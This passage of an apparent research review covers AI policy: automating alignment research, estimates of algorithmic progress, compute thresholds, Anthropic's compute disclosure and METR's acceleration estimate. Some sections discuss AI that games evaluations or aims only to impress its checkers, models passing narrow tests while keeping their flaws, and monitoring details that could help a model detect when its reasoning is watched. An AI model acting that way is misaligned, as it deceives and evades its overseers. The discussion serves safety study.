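The experiments suggest that documents influence a model mainly where later training doesn't settle what the right behaviour is. When later training conflicts with the documents, it tends to override them. That is a serious limitation, because a flawed practice environment, like the ones Anthropic has found in its own training, acts like those 164 examples. Developers may therefore get more from improving the reinforcement learning itself. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding good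 behaviour in realistic scenarios improved dozens of measures, including in areas the training hadn't covered.

### Handing alignment research to AI

People who expect AI to do most research soon prioritize getting trustworthy alignment research out of it. OpenAI made this its official plan in 2023, when it set up a team to build an automated alignment researcher and promised the team 20 percent of the compute the company had secured. The team broke up the following year.

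AI systems already do a good deal of this work. Tice and colleagues used them to write almost 15 million documents and all of the test scenarios. Baines and colleagues used them to suggest and run experiments under supervision. In one of Anthropic's methods, Claude rewrites sample advice to fit the constitution better, and a second model learns from the result. Kutasov and colleagues found that the second model misbehaved in about 1 percent of tests with the rewriting step and 19 percent without it.

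How much automation could speed up alignment research depends on what limits that research, and researchers disagree about that. Compute clearly limits researchers outside the big companies. Each of Tice's training runs took about 20,000 H100 chip-hours, too many to repeat the experiment and check how much chance affected the results. Larsen and Dean's cap on capabilities research would help, since companies could give some of the freed chips to safety researchers.

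Christiano thought in 2016 that ideas were scarcer, because nobody yet knew which experiments to run for the most appealing proposals. AI may now help with ideas too. Byrnes cites the Riemann hypothesis as a problem nobody had solved despite a large prize, and AI helped prove it in November 2026. Byrnes also predicted that language models would remain research tools comparable to programming software, which looks doubtful given how much of Anthropic's research Claude now leads.

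Alignment research is harder to check than a mathematical proof, though. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team, argued that judging alignment research is easier than producing it, so people could supervise AI that produced it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes replies that wrong alignment ideas have often impressed people, and an AI that aimed only to impress them could exploit this.

The recent experiments mostly support Byrnes here. When Anthropic trained a model on scenarios much like those in its own test, the model did better on the test but no better on a broader audit. Baines's two models talked about the charter in the same way but then chose different crews. In both cases, a model that still had the problem would have passed an obvious check.

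If checking is the bottleneck, automation helps capabilities research more than alignment research. Suppose a team spends four days running experiments and one day checking the results. An AI that ran the experiments instantly would make the team five times faster. If checking took half the team's time, the same AI would only double its speed. Capabilities researchers are usually closer to the first case because they can often check results with a test score. Better methods of checking are therefore more valuable than a larger supply of AI-written proposals. Byrnes adds that AI of the new kind would find it much easier to invent superintelligence than to solve alignment, so there would be hardly any time to use its help once it became available.

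### When safety research speeds up AI

Alignment research can also make AI more capable. In *AI alignment topics*, Christiano offered funding for work that "advances AI alignment more than it advances AI in general". A paper that saves alignment researchers two months is worth publishing if it brings dangerous AI one month closer, but not if it brings it three months closer. Nobody can measure these effects precisely, but how much a paper speeds up dangerous AI depends a good deal on which input to AI progress is scarce.

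If chips are the bottleneck, a safety technique that uses extra compute gives competitors little help, and experiments on it use chips that might otherwise make models stronger. Safety research is more likely to speed up AI progress by attracting money for more chips. For example, training on human feedback began partly as alignment research, and OpenAI used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Byrnes thinks such training makes models more cooperative and slightly less intelligent. But cooperative models attracted customers and investors, who paid for many more chips.

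If the scarce input is a new algorithm, a few pages of explanation could do far more damage. Byrnes thinks the brain's main learning algorithm is in the cortex and its reward function is mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. If so, publishing research on human kindness is much safer than publishing an explanation of how the cortex learns. He also warns that researchers looking for a successor to language models often describe their work as improving "robustness" or "controllability". He believes most of them are sincere, but these labels are still a poor guide to whether the work is safe to publish. MIRI once kept much of its research secret out of a similar concern.

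Alignment data looks safer to share. Tice and colleagues released about 11 billion tokens of it, and a rival who trained on it would probably get a slightly weaker model. But published research also becomes training data. Tice and colleagues trained a model on data from which they had removed text that included papers on how AI might deceive people, and it behaved better than the model trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that developers may also need to filter out detailed descriptions of monitoring, because these could help a model tell when somebody is reading its reasoning.

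Alignment research may have the largest side effects on capabilities if AI researchers are the scarce input. An AI that can carry out a long alignment project without supervision can probably carry out a capabilities project too, and a company with better monitoring can safely run more of both. Secrecy would limit what competitors learn, but it wouldn't slow the company's own progress, and it would make safety claims harder to check. Baines and colleagues can't say whether their discouraging results apply to frontier models, because the companies that train those models don't publish enough about their methods.

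## How much of past progress came from each input

Several of these strategies depend on how fast algorithms improve, because that affects how long a limit on chips will stay effective and how much a leaked method is worth. Researchers usually measure the rate by how much less training compute developers need each year to get the same result. Their estimates differ widely, from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, largely because they measure different things.

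### Predicting text

The older standard figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 compared 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. For each model they collected its loss on a standard set of texts, its number of parameters and the amount of text it had trained on. They then fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data both become more effective every year:

loss = A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective data)^β

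A, B, α and β are constants. A 2020 model counts as larger than a 2015 model with the same number of parameters, because its developers knew how to use parameters better. After trying about 90 versions of this equation, the paper estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved every eight months, a fall of about 3-fold a year. The interval is wide, from 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to anything from 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year.

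The central estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms between 2014 and 2023, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. From these figures, the researchers put compute's share of progress at slightly under two-thirds. But they never observed a 22,000-fold gain between any two models, and they warn against assuming that modern methods would let a tiny model match a huge one. Davidson points out that the measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the size of the training run, because some methods help large runs more than small ones.

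The study also covers only pretraining, a limitation that has become more serious. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's December article, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests rose from 130 to 140.5. Pretraining loss alone would therefore show no progress over those eight months.

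In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that capability scores have not accelerated as sharply as the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Loss is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI as a whole is improving.

### Combining many tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability more directly. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed models and benchmarks on one scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. They then related capability to training compute:

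capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To separate the two, they estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family use the same methods but different amounts of compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. For the models with the best algorithms at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, it fell 9-fold a year.

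The weak point is k, which is based on only 12 models. The Llama 2 family alone implies 4-fold progress a year, while the Llama 3.1 family implies 20-fold. The full range for the 6-fold estimate is 1-fold to 50-fold. The estimate also excludes distilled models where they could be identified, because the compute for their final training run doesn't include the compute used for the teacher model.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how much frontier progress came from algorithms. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year even if training compute had stayed constant, which is a little over half. The estimate of 0.3 has a range of 0.1 to 0.5, so the share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths. *My picture of the present in AI* makes an informed guess of perhaps 60 to 80 percent for 2026.

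Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models began to improve almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies started using large amounts of reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The blogger nostalgebraist added in November 2026 (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*) that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. He suspects that Anthropic simply adopted the same kind of training later. If so, METR overestimated AI's contribution to research when it attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI.

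### Matching an existing model

Aaron Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft agreement, studied catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and combines Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute with an index that averages ten capability tests. For each level of the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model.

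The median line falls 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the levels he trusted more falls almost 60-fold. As a check, he compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies a rate of about 40-fold a year.

A commenter objected that the result was driven by two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of extra compute to make up for weaker methods. If the first model to reach a level of capability uses more compute than it needs, the next model to reach it makes progress look faster than it was. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3 about a week later with far less compute, but few would attribute that difference to a week of progress in the field.

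Scher repeated the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim, but still thought the average had changed a lot for the removal of two data points and preferred the median. The median does seem better, because the separate lines range from 2-fold a year at one level to 30,000-fold at another.

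Even the median may be too high, because developers of newer models are more likely to have trained them for these tests, and because reasoning models use extra compute when they answer, which the study doesn't count. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried nearly the same method in an appendix and got a median of about 10-fold, with a range of 2-fold to 400-fold, but they considered it less reliable than their main method. Scher replies that the main method's crucial number comes from just three model families. He expected 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. The commenter's forecast for one level of capability implied about 13-fold, so the two disagreed much less than it first seemed.

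Followers can progress faster than the frontier because they know that the result is possible and can train on the leading model's answers. Scher counts the gains from these advantages as progress. That makes sense for estimating how fast a capability will spread, but not for estimating how fast the leader could move with nobody to copy.

### Shared methods and secret sauce

All of these estimates combine methods that everyone uses with methods that one company keeps to itself. Mertens and colleagues tried to separate them. Their 809 models date from October 2022 to March 2025, and their measure of performance is MMLU-Pro, a test made up of hard multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They fitted this equation:

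log-odds of a correct answer = 0.79 × log10(training compute) + period + company + remainder

Log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's score after correcting for guesses. An increase of 0.79 raises the corrected score from 50 to 69 percent. The period term captures progress that all developers share. The company term captures each developer's "secret sauce", which includes better data and stronger teacher models as well as algorithms. The remainder is whatever makes one model better or worse than its developer's other models.

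To explain progress at the frontier, they compared the best model at the start of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5:

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Company methods | +0.3 |
| Remainder | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

GPT-4.5 used an estimated 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. Compute accounts for more than the whole gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, because GPT-4.5 did worse than OpenAI's other models would predict for its size. Shared progress over the whole period had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

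Methods mattered much more among smaller models. Microsoft needed about a sixtieth as much compute as small developers for the same score, while DeepSeek, despite its reputation for efficiency, needed a little under half as much. Even within one company, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. Some of this efficiency probably comes from uncounted compute used to train other models. The smallest major-company model to reach a modest score was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which was cut down from a much larger model, and its compute figure appears to leave out the larger model's training.

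One of the two main weaknesses of the finding about the frontier is that the researchers had to rely on a website's guesses for the training compute of most large proprietary models, including GPT-4.5. This probably matters less than it sounds. Even if the guess for GPT-4.5 were ten times too high, compute would still have grown 500-fold. Scale also remained dominant when the researchers left those models out.

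The more serious weakness is that they excluded reasoning models such as o1 because they didn't know how much compute those models used to answer questions. When they added ten of these models back, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor. Their data also ends before most of the gains from reinforcement learning.

### Anthropic's disclosure

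In December 2026 Kaplan gave a very different account of the frontier, writing that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. He said this let Anthropic train most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some had used considerably less. backslashN notes that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning.

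Many outsiders had assumed that leading models used more training compute. Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had put them at roughly 10^27 FLOP (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Mertens's estimate for GPT-4.5 is higher, about 4 × 10^27. If that estimate is right, some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than a fortieth as much compute as GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. Either the estimate is much too high, or better methods have more than made up for a large cut in training compute.

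Kaplan and Mertens could both be right, because they describe mostly different periods. Companies may have relied on larger training runs until early 2025 and on better methods since then. Kaplan didn't publish the compute used for each model, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how much larger runs and better methods each contributed. His claim is still fairly credible, because Anthropic gave up competitive information to make it and supports a lower legal threshold that it expects to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

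The statement covers only "most" models, and the exceptions may be the ones that matter most. In the discussion of backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement would still be true if Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had all used more than 10^26 FLOP. He guesses that several of the Opus 4 models used less than that and that Opus 5.5 probably didn't. He also guesses that the model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed until January will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If he is right, Anthropic is still scaling up its largest training runs, though from a lower level than people thought.

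Kaplan also wrote that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. 机器之心 explains that companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $70 million, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost less than 1 percent of that quarter's spending. Serving customers accounts for some of the rest, but a company that trains each model cheaply can still need an enormous number of chips to discover how to do so.

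Any division of credit between compute and algorithms is somewhat misleading, because the studies count only the compute used to train each model. A method that took thousands of experiments to find is counted as algorithmic progress, even though those experiments also used compute.

### Thresholds and treaties after the disclosure

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic's disclosure means a model can advance the frontier while staying below that threshold. Under SB 53, a company that has trained one model above the threshold still has to publish a safety framework, but the duties that apply to each frontier model don't cover the company's models below it. McCandlish said that relying only on a 10^26 threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside the rules.

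Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家. Sacks objected that such a threshold could burden smaller companies and help the richest ones. A revenue test would address most of that problem. The lower threshold might not stay effective for long, because a tenfold cut would offset about two years of algorithmic progress at 3-fold a year, but only ten months at Scher's median rate.

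Moving the threshold may not be enough. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, even without limiting the speed of its own research. McCandlish therefore wants regulators to look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of each run. The disclosure also strengthens the case for rules triggered by a company's total spending, because a company can't stay below a spending threshold by training more efficiently.

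An international agreement needs a way to detect secret training runs as well as rules for declared ones. At the speed assumed in MIRI's draft, about 3,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in a year. They would draw roughly 4 megawatts. The cluster that Sastry and colleagues use to show how easily inspectors could find one is much larger, with 20,000 chips drawing 25 megawatts. MIRI's draft would still cover the smaller cluster, because it requires monitoring for any group of more than 16 chips, but inspectors would have to find facilities of a few thousand chips, not only the largest data centres.

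Plan A has a harder problem because it would make most research public. Anthropic had to pay for the experiments it needed to learn how to train strong models cheaply, whereas a secret project under Plan A could use the published results and pay only for the final training run. This is one reason to expect a shorter pause, as a commenter on backslashN's post did.

The secret project would still lack the model weights and some of the training data, which would remain under guard. Nvidia's and Microsoft's small models suggest that a good teacher model or dataset can improve a model a great deal. The legal companies would also have far more chips, so a secret project that matched today's models might still be years behind those companies. That would reassure a government worried about losing a race, but not one that thinks today's most capable models are already too dangerous to spread.

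### Matching the estimate to the strategy

A government that wants to keep a particular capability from spreading needs to know the catch-up rate, including gains from distillation and later training. Scher's median of 16-fold a year is the most relevant estimate for deciding how quickly to lower a compute threshold, but it is probably too high for a long moratorium. He measured it while the leading companies kept releasing stronger models for others to learn from. A moratorium would stop those releases, though others could still copy existing models.

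For a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, the source of progress at the frontier matters most. The results of Mertens and colleagues supported export controls for the period up to early 2025. If better methods have dominated since then, a rival with fewer chips could do better than those results imply, provided it can find or copy the methods. Finding them would require research compute, which export controls also restrict.

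The value of secrecy depends on how much of a company's advantage comes from methods its rivals don't have. Aschenbrenner estimated that secrecy could be worth up to 10 to 100 times more compute. In the "company methods" row of Mertens's comparison, those methods are worth only about 2.4 times more compute, though the gaps among smaller models were as large as Aschenbrenner's figure. Aschenbrenner was mostly predicting the value of discoveries that companies had yet to make, so the comparison doesn't refute him. But it does suggest that secrecy would have done more to stop small developers from building efficient models than to protect the leaders from each other. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that proprietary methods could slow developers with little compute, but that these developers would keep catching up in the long run as long as some progress was shared.

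Someone choosing between a research ban and a compute cap needs to know how fast the frontier would advance if only compute grew or only algorithms improved. The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is that the frontier would have advanced at a little under half its usual speed without algorithmic progress, and at a little over half without growth in training compute. The second figure assumes that researchers would keep finding better algorithms at the same rate even if training runs stopped growing, which the study didn't test.

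## Whether better algorithms need more compute

Algorithmic progress could depend on chips in two ways. Some methods may help only in large training runs, and researchers may need a lot of chips to discover new ones. If both are true, a limit on chips slows both compute growth and algorithmic progress, and governments have less need to restrict research. If neither is true, algorithms will keep improving even under a strict cap, and the cap will protect less every year.

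### Gains that grow with the training run

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They took a small transformer and removed one improvement at a time, such as a better training procedure or a newer way of encoding word order. After each removal, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

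Most of the improvements raised training efficiency by less than a factor of two. The researchers also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the main type of language model before it. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, but the actual advantage was 7.9-fold because the improvements overlap. Using published estimates, the researchers put the combined gain from everything they hadn't tested at less than tenfold. In small training runs, then, the tested and untested improvements together raised efficiency less than 100-fold.

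They found much of the missing gain by looking at larger runs. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of similar sizes, and fitted a scaling law to each type. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The fitted curves imply that it would need about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017's training runs.

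An advantage grows like this when one scaling law is steeper than the other. If b is the LSTM's exponent and b′ the transformer's, the transformer's advantage in a run with compute C is

advantage = constant × C^(b′/b − 1)

If b′ were 20 percent larger than b, for example, the advantage would grow about 1.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. If the exponents are equal, the advantage is the same at every scale. The researchers found roughly this when they compared a modern transformer with one that lacked the main refinements made since 2017.

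They identified one other scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Scaling laws published in 2020 favoured larger models. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" laws showed that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. Following the 2020 laws was only slightly inefficient in small runs but more so in large ones.

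At 2023 scale, the calculation accounts for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. The switch to the transformer contributes a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88 percent of the total gain on a log scale (ln(352 × 3.7) / ln 3,360).

This changes what a yearly rate of algorithmic progress means. The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so a single invention could look like a steady stream of new ones as it was used in larger runs. Capping the size of training runs would have stopped most of that apparent progress without restricting research.

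It also suggests that small developers gain less from new algorithms than the usual rates imply. A 100-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 averages about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a dangerous capability would take more than 20 years to fall from 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP, compared with about eight years at 3-fold a year.

A government shouldn't rely on those 20 years, though. Gundlach and colleagues mainly studied model design, and they put the gain from better data at no more than 3-fold, an estimate they call highly uncertain. But the test of public model recipes and text collections described earlier found a 12-fold gain from newer data, in runs of only 10^19 FLOP. Small developers can also distil larger models. The 88 percent is also a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the scaling experiments was thousands of times smaller than the leading models of 2023.

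Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls scale-dependence moderate evidence that restricting research but not chips would be ineffective. If developers keep getting more chips, they can get more out of methods that are already known. Under Plan A, regulators would slow algorithmic work while compute grew about 100-fold by 2033, so some of the algorithmic progress they meant to slow would happen anyway.

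### What it takes to find an idea

An idea that helps only at scale may still take little compute to find. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a technique that reduces the memory a model needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its value wasn't obvious. It became important as models grew.

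In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute such discoveries took. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he used the original paper to add up the operations in its experiments and calculate the combined speed of the chips used. The transformer took 4 × 10^19 operations. Its inventors used a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

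Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Some still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for training large models across many chips, required the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, twice as many as in Barnett's test.

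The two studies seem to disagree about whether better algorithms need compute because one measures the compute needed to use an idea and the other measures the compute needed to discover it. For example, a strict cap on compute would not have stopped Google's researchers from inventing the transformer, but it would have kept everyone from the large training runs in which it became hundreds of times better than the LSTM.

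A chip limit could therefore leave a stock of known methods that would deliver their full benefits soon after the limit ended. Researchers wouldn't know exactly which methods these were, because they couldn't test them at scale. That would slow them down at first, but probably not for long if they suddenly had plenty of chips.

Barnett's method could understate how much compute it takes to discover better algorithms. He counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea, so he left out failed attempts, earlier work it built on, and later tests in larger models. If a team has to try ten ideas to find one that works, its research could use ten times as much compute as the experiments in the successful paper. He also relied on open models, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may need more compute for the methods they keep secret. And he left out post-training, where much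 of the recent progress has come from.

But researchers under a compute cap would adapt. They could use smaller models, run their chips for longer and abandon weak ideas sooner. Barnett thinks they might also turn to methods that need little compute to develop or use. This would be a problem for a treaty, because those methods are the most useful to a small secret project.

Counting innovations also doesn't measure how much each one contributed to progress. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a cap that allowed half the innovations could have preserved nearly all of the progress or hardly any, depending on which half it allowed. In this case the most valuable innovation was among those that took the least compute to discover, which supports Barnett's conclusion about discovery.

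Discovering better algorithms is taking more compute, however. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the number used grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips were getting cheaper. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s, and those that involve substantial training will typically need 10^24 operations. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow algorithmic progress. Such caps would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

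### How far researchers can replace chips

If a cap makes experiments scarce, a company could try to compensate with more or better researchers. Whether this works depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Tadepalli's formula, which comes from Ryan Greenblatt, assumes that it can do so fairly well:

pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Extra researchers become less useful as their number grows, but there is no limit to what they can achieve with the same chips.

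Labour and compute could instead be strong complements, which means that each is of little use without the other. One formula for this is

pace = 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute)

The pace starts at 1 when both inputs are 1. If compute stays at 1, the pace can never exceed 2, however much labour the company adds:

| Labour, with compute fixed at 1 | Pace if labour can replace compute | Pace if they are strong complements |
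|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 1.98 |

The difference matters most when AI systems make research labour plentiful. Suppose a company has 100 units of labour and a government halves its research compute. The pace falls by 27 percent under the first formula, as it would with any amount of labour, and by almost half under the second. If the second formula is right, a limit on research compute would slow progress more as AI took over research, because compute would be the only scarce input left.

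Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which formula is more accurate, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic version, which counts all research compute, labour and compute are substitutes. In the other version, which counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its best models, they are complements. If a company's research compute grows tenfold but a frontier training run also becomes ten times larger, the company can't run any more frontier-scale experiments than before.

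The choice between the two versions therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, the basic version is better. Barnett's figures support it somewhat. The compute used in published innovations grew 2.5-fold a year while the compute used in notable training runs grew 4.1-fold, so researchers were finding new methods with experiments that kept shrinking relative to the largest models. But those figures leave out the large tests that companies run privately before they trust a new method. With data on only four companies, neither version deserves much confidence.

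Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's paper on compute slowdowns assumes that compute is the bottleneck. A standard economic model of innovation, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI, helps explain why their conclusion is so strong:

yearly growth in efficiency = (research input)^λ / (efficiency)^β

Here λ measures how much extra research input helps, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. For efficiency to keep growing at a constant rate, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. This requires

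growth in efficiency = (λ/β) × growth in research input

If compute is the input to algorithmic research, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Since training compute also grows half as fast, overall AI progress runs at half speed. Becker (2025), in *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, asks what this would mean if compute growth slowed around 2028. If the growth rate halved at the start of that year, a system that could do a month of a person's work would arrive about four years later, instead of two years later under the old trend.

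That would be a large effect from a policy that didn't apply to research, but it would disappear if AI researchers could make up for the missing chips. Anthropic's recent progress provides some evidence on whether they can.

### What sped up Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, computing and staffing. METR's main result, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests.

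Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers.

METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this last finding.

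Cotra, who did not take part in METR's study, calculates how much more productive AI must have made Anthropic's researchers. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to provide all the extra speed. To double the growth rate of effective compute, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before if they used to supply half of that growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to supply two-thirds.

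Labour is only one input to that improvement. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and research compute follows its old trend, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the speedup. Allowing for some uncertainty about the speedup, Cotra estimates that labour has to grow by a factor of 4 to 9. She raises this to perhaps 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

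These figures would be very hard to explain if labour and compute were strong complements. Under the second formula above, even unlimited labour can't more than double the pace of algorithmic progress without extra research compute. But Cotra's calculation requires the pace to rise 2.5 to 3 times. Either labour can replace compute better than that formula implies, or Anthropic's research compute grew faster than before.

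METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. Tadepalli thinks research compute did grow faster, because a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more chips. He assumes that Anthropic increased research compute in proportion to the productivity gain from AI. Under his formula, AI then accounts for 55 percent of the resulting speedup and research compute for 45 percent. Applying that split to the 80 percent of the acceleration that METR credits to AI attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to research compute.

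Anthropic's algorithms could have come to improve 2.5 times as fast in very different ways. AI could have made its researchers about five times as productive while research compute stayed on its old trend, or research labour and compute could both have risen 2.5-fold above their trends. Staff reports of a 12-fold productivity gain favour the first explanation, though people often misjudge their own productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold gain from Anthropic's Mythos model very unlikely, which favours the second.

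Tadepalli's assumption that research compute rose proportionally is probably too strong. Extra chips for research must be bought or diverted from training and serving customers, and both options become more costly as the company takes more. The less research compute rose, the more of the credit AI deserves. Anthropic could largely settle this by publishing how much compute it used for research before and after October 2025.

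His case for limiting research compute depends much less on what caused the recent acceleration. The effect of a limit depends on the exponent of 0.45, which he assumed. By that formula, halving research compute slows software progress by 27 percent whether AI caused 44 percent of the recent acceleration or all of it. So the case for a cap holds even if METR's figure is right, and it would be stronger if labour and compute were closer complements than the formula assumes.

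### A software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion would happen on a roughly fixed stock of chips, so it is the hardest case for policies that limit chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates a 60 percent chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. But *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes wide disagreement among experts about whether such an explosion would happen, partly because software progress may depend on compute.

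Many models of the explosion turn on a number called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

In the economic model above, r equals λ/β. Once AI does the research, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms roughly doubles the research that the same chips can do. If r is above 1, this extra research more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows.

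Growth in the number of chips shortens the doubling times but doesn't determine which of these happens. *More compute -> people run more experiments -> higher chance to discover better algorithms* explains that the product of two exponentials is only an exponential. By the same reasoning, freezing the stock of chips would not rule out an explosion. To prevent one, a government would have to reduce the chips available for research, which would work best if labour and compute were strong complements.

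Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI is to accelerating without additional outside inputs. They calculated that for this to happen, a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated the actual gain at about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, and they think it has been rising. They published in September 2026, before METR's report, and the large productivity gains that Cotra infers would bring the estimate closer to the 15 percent threshold.

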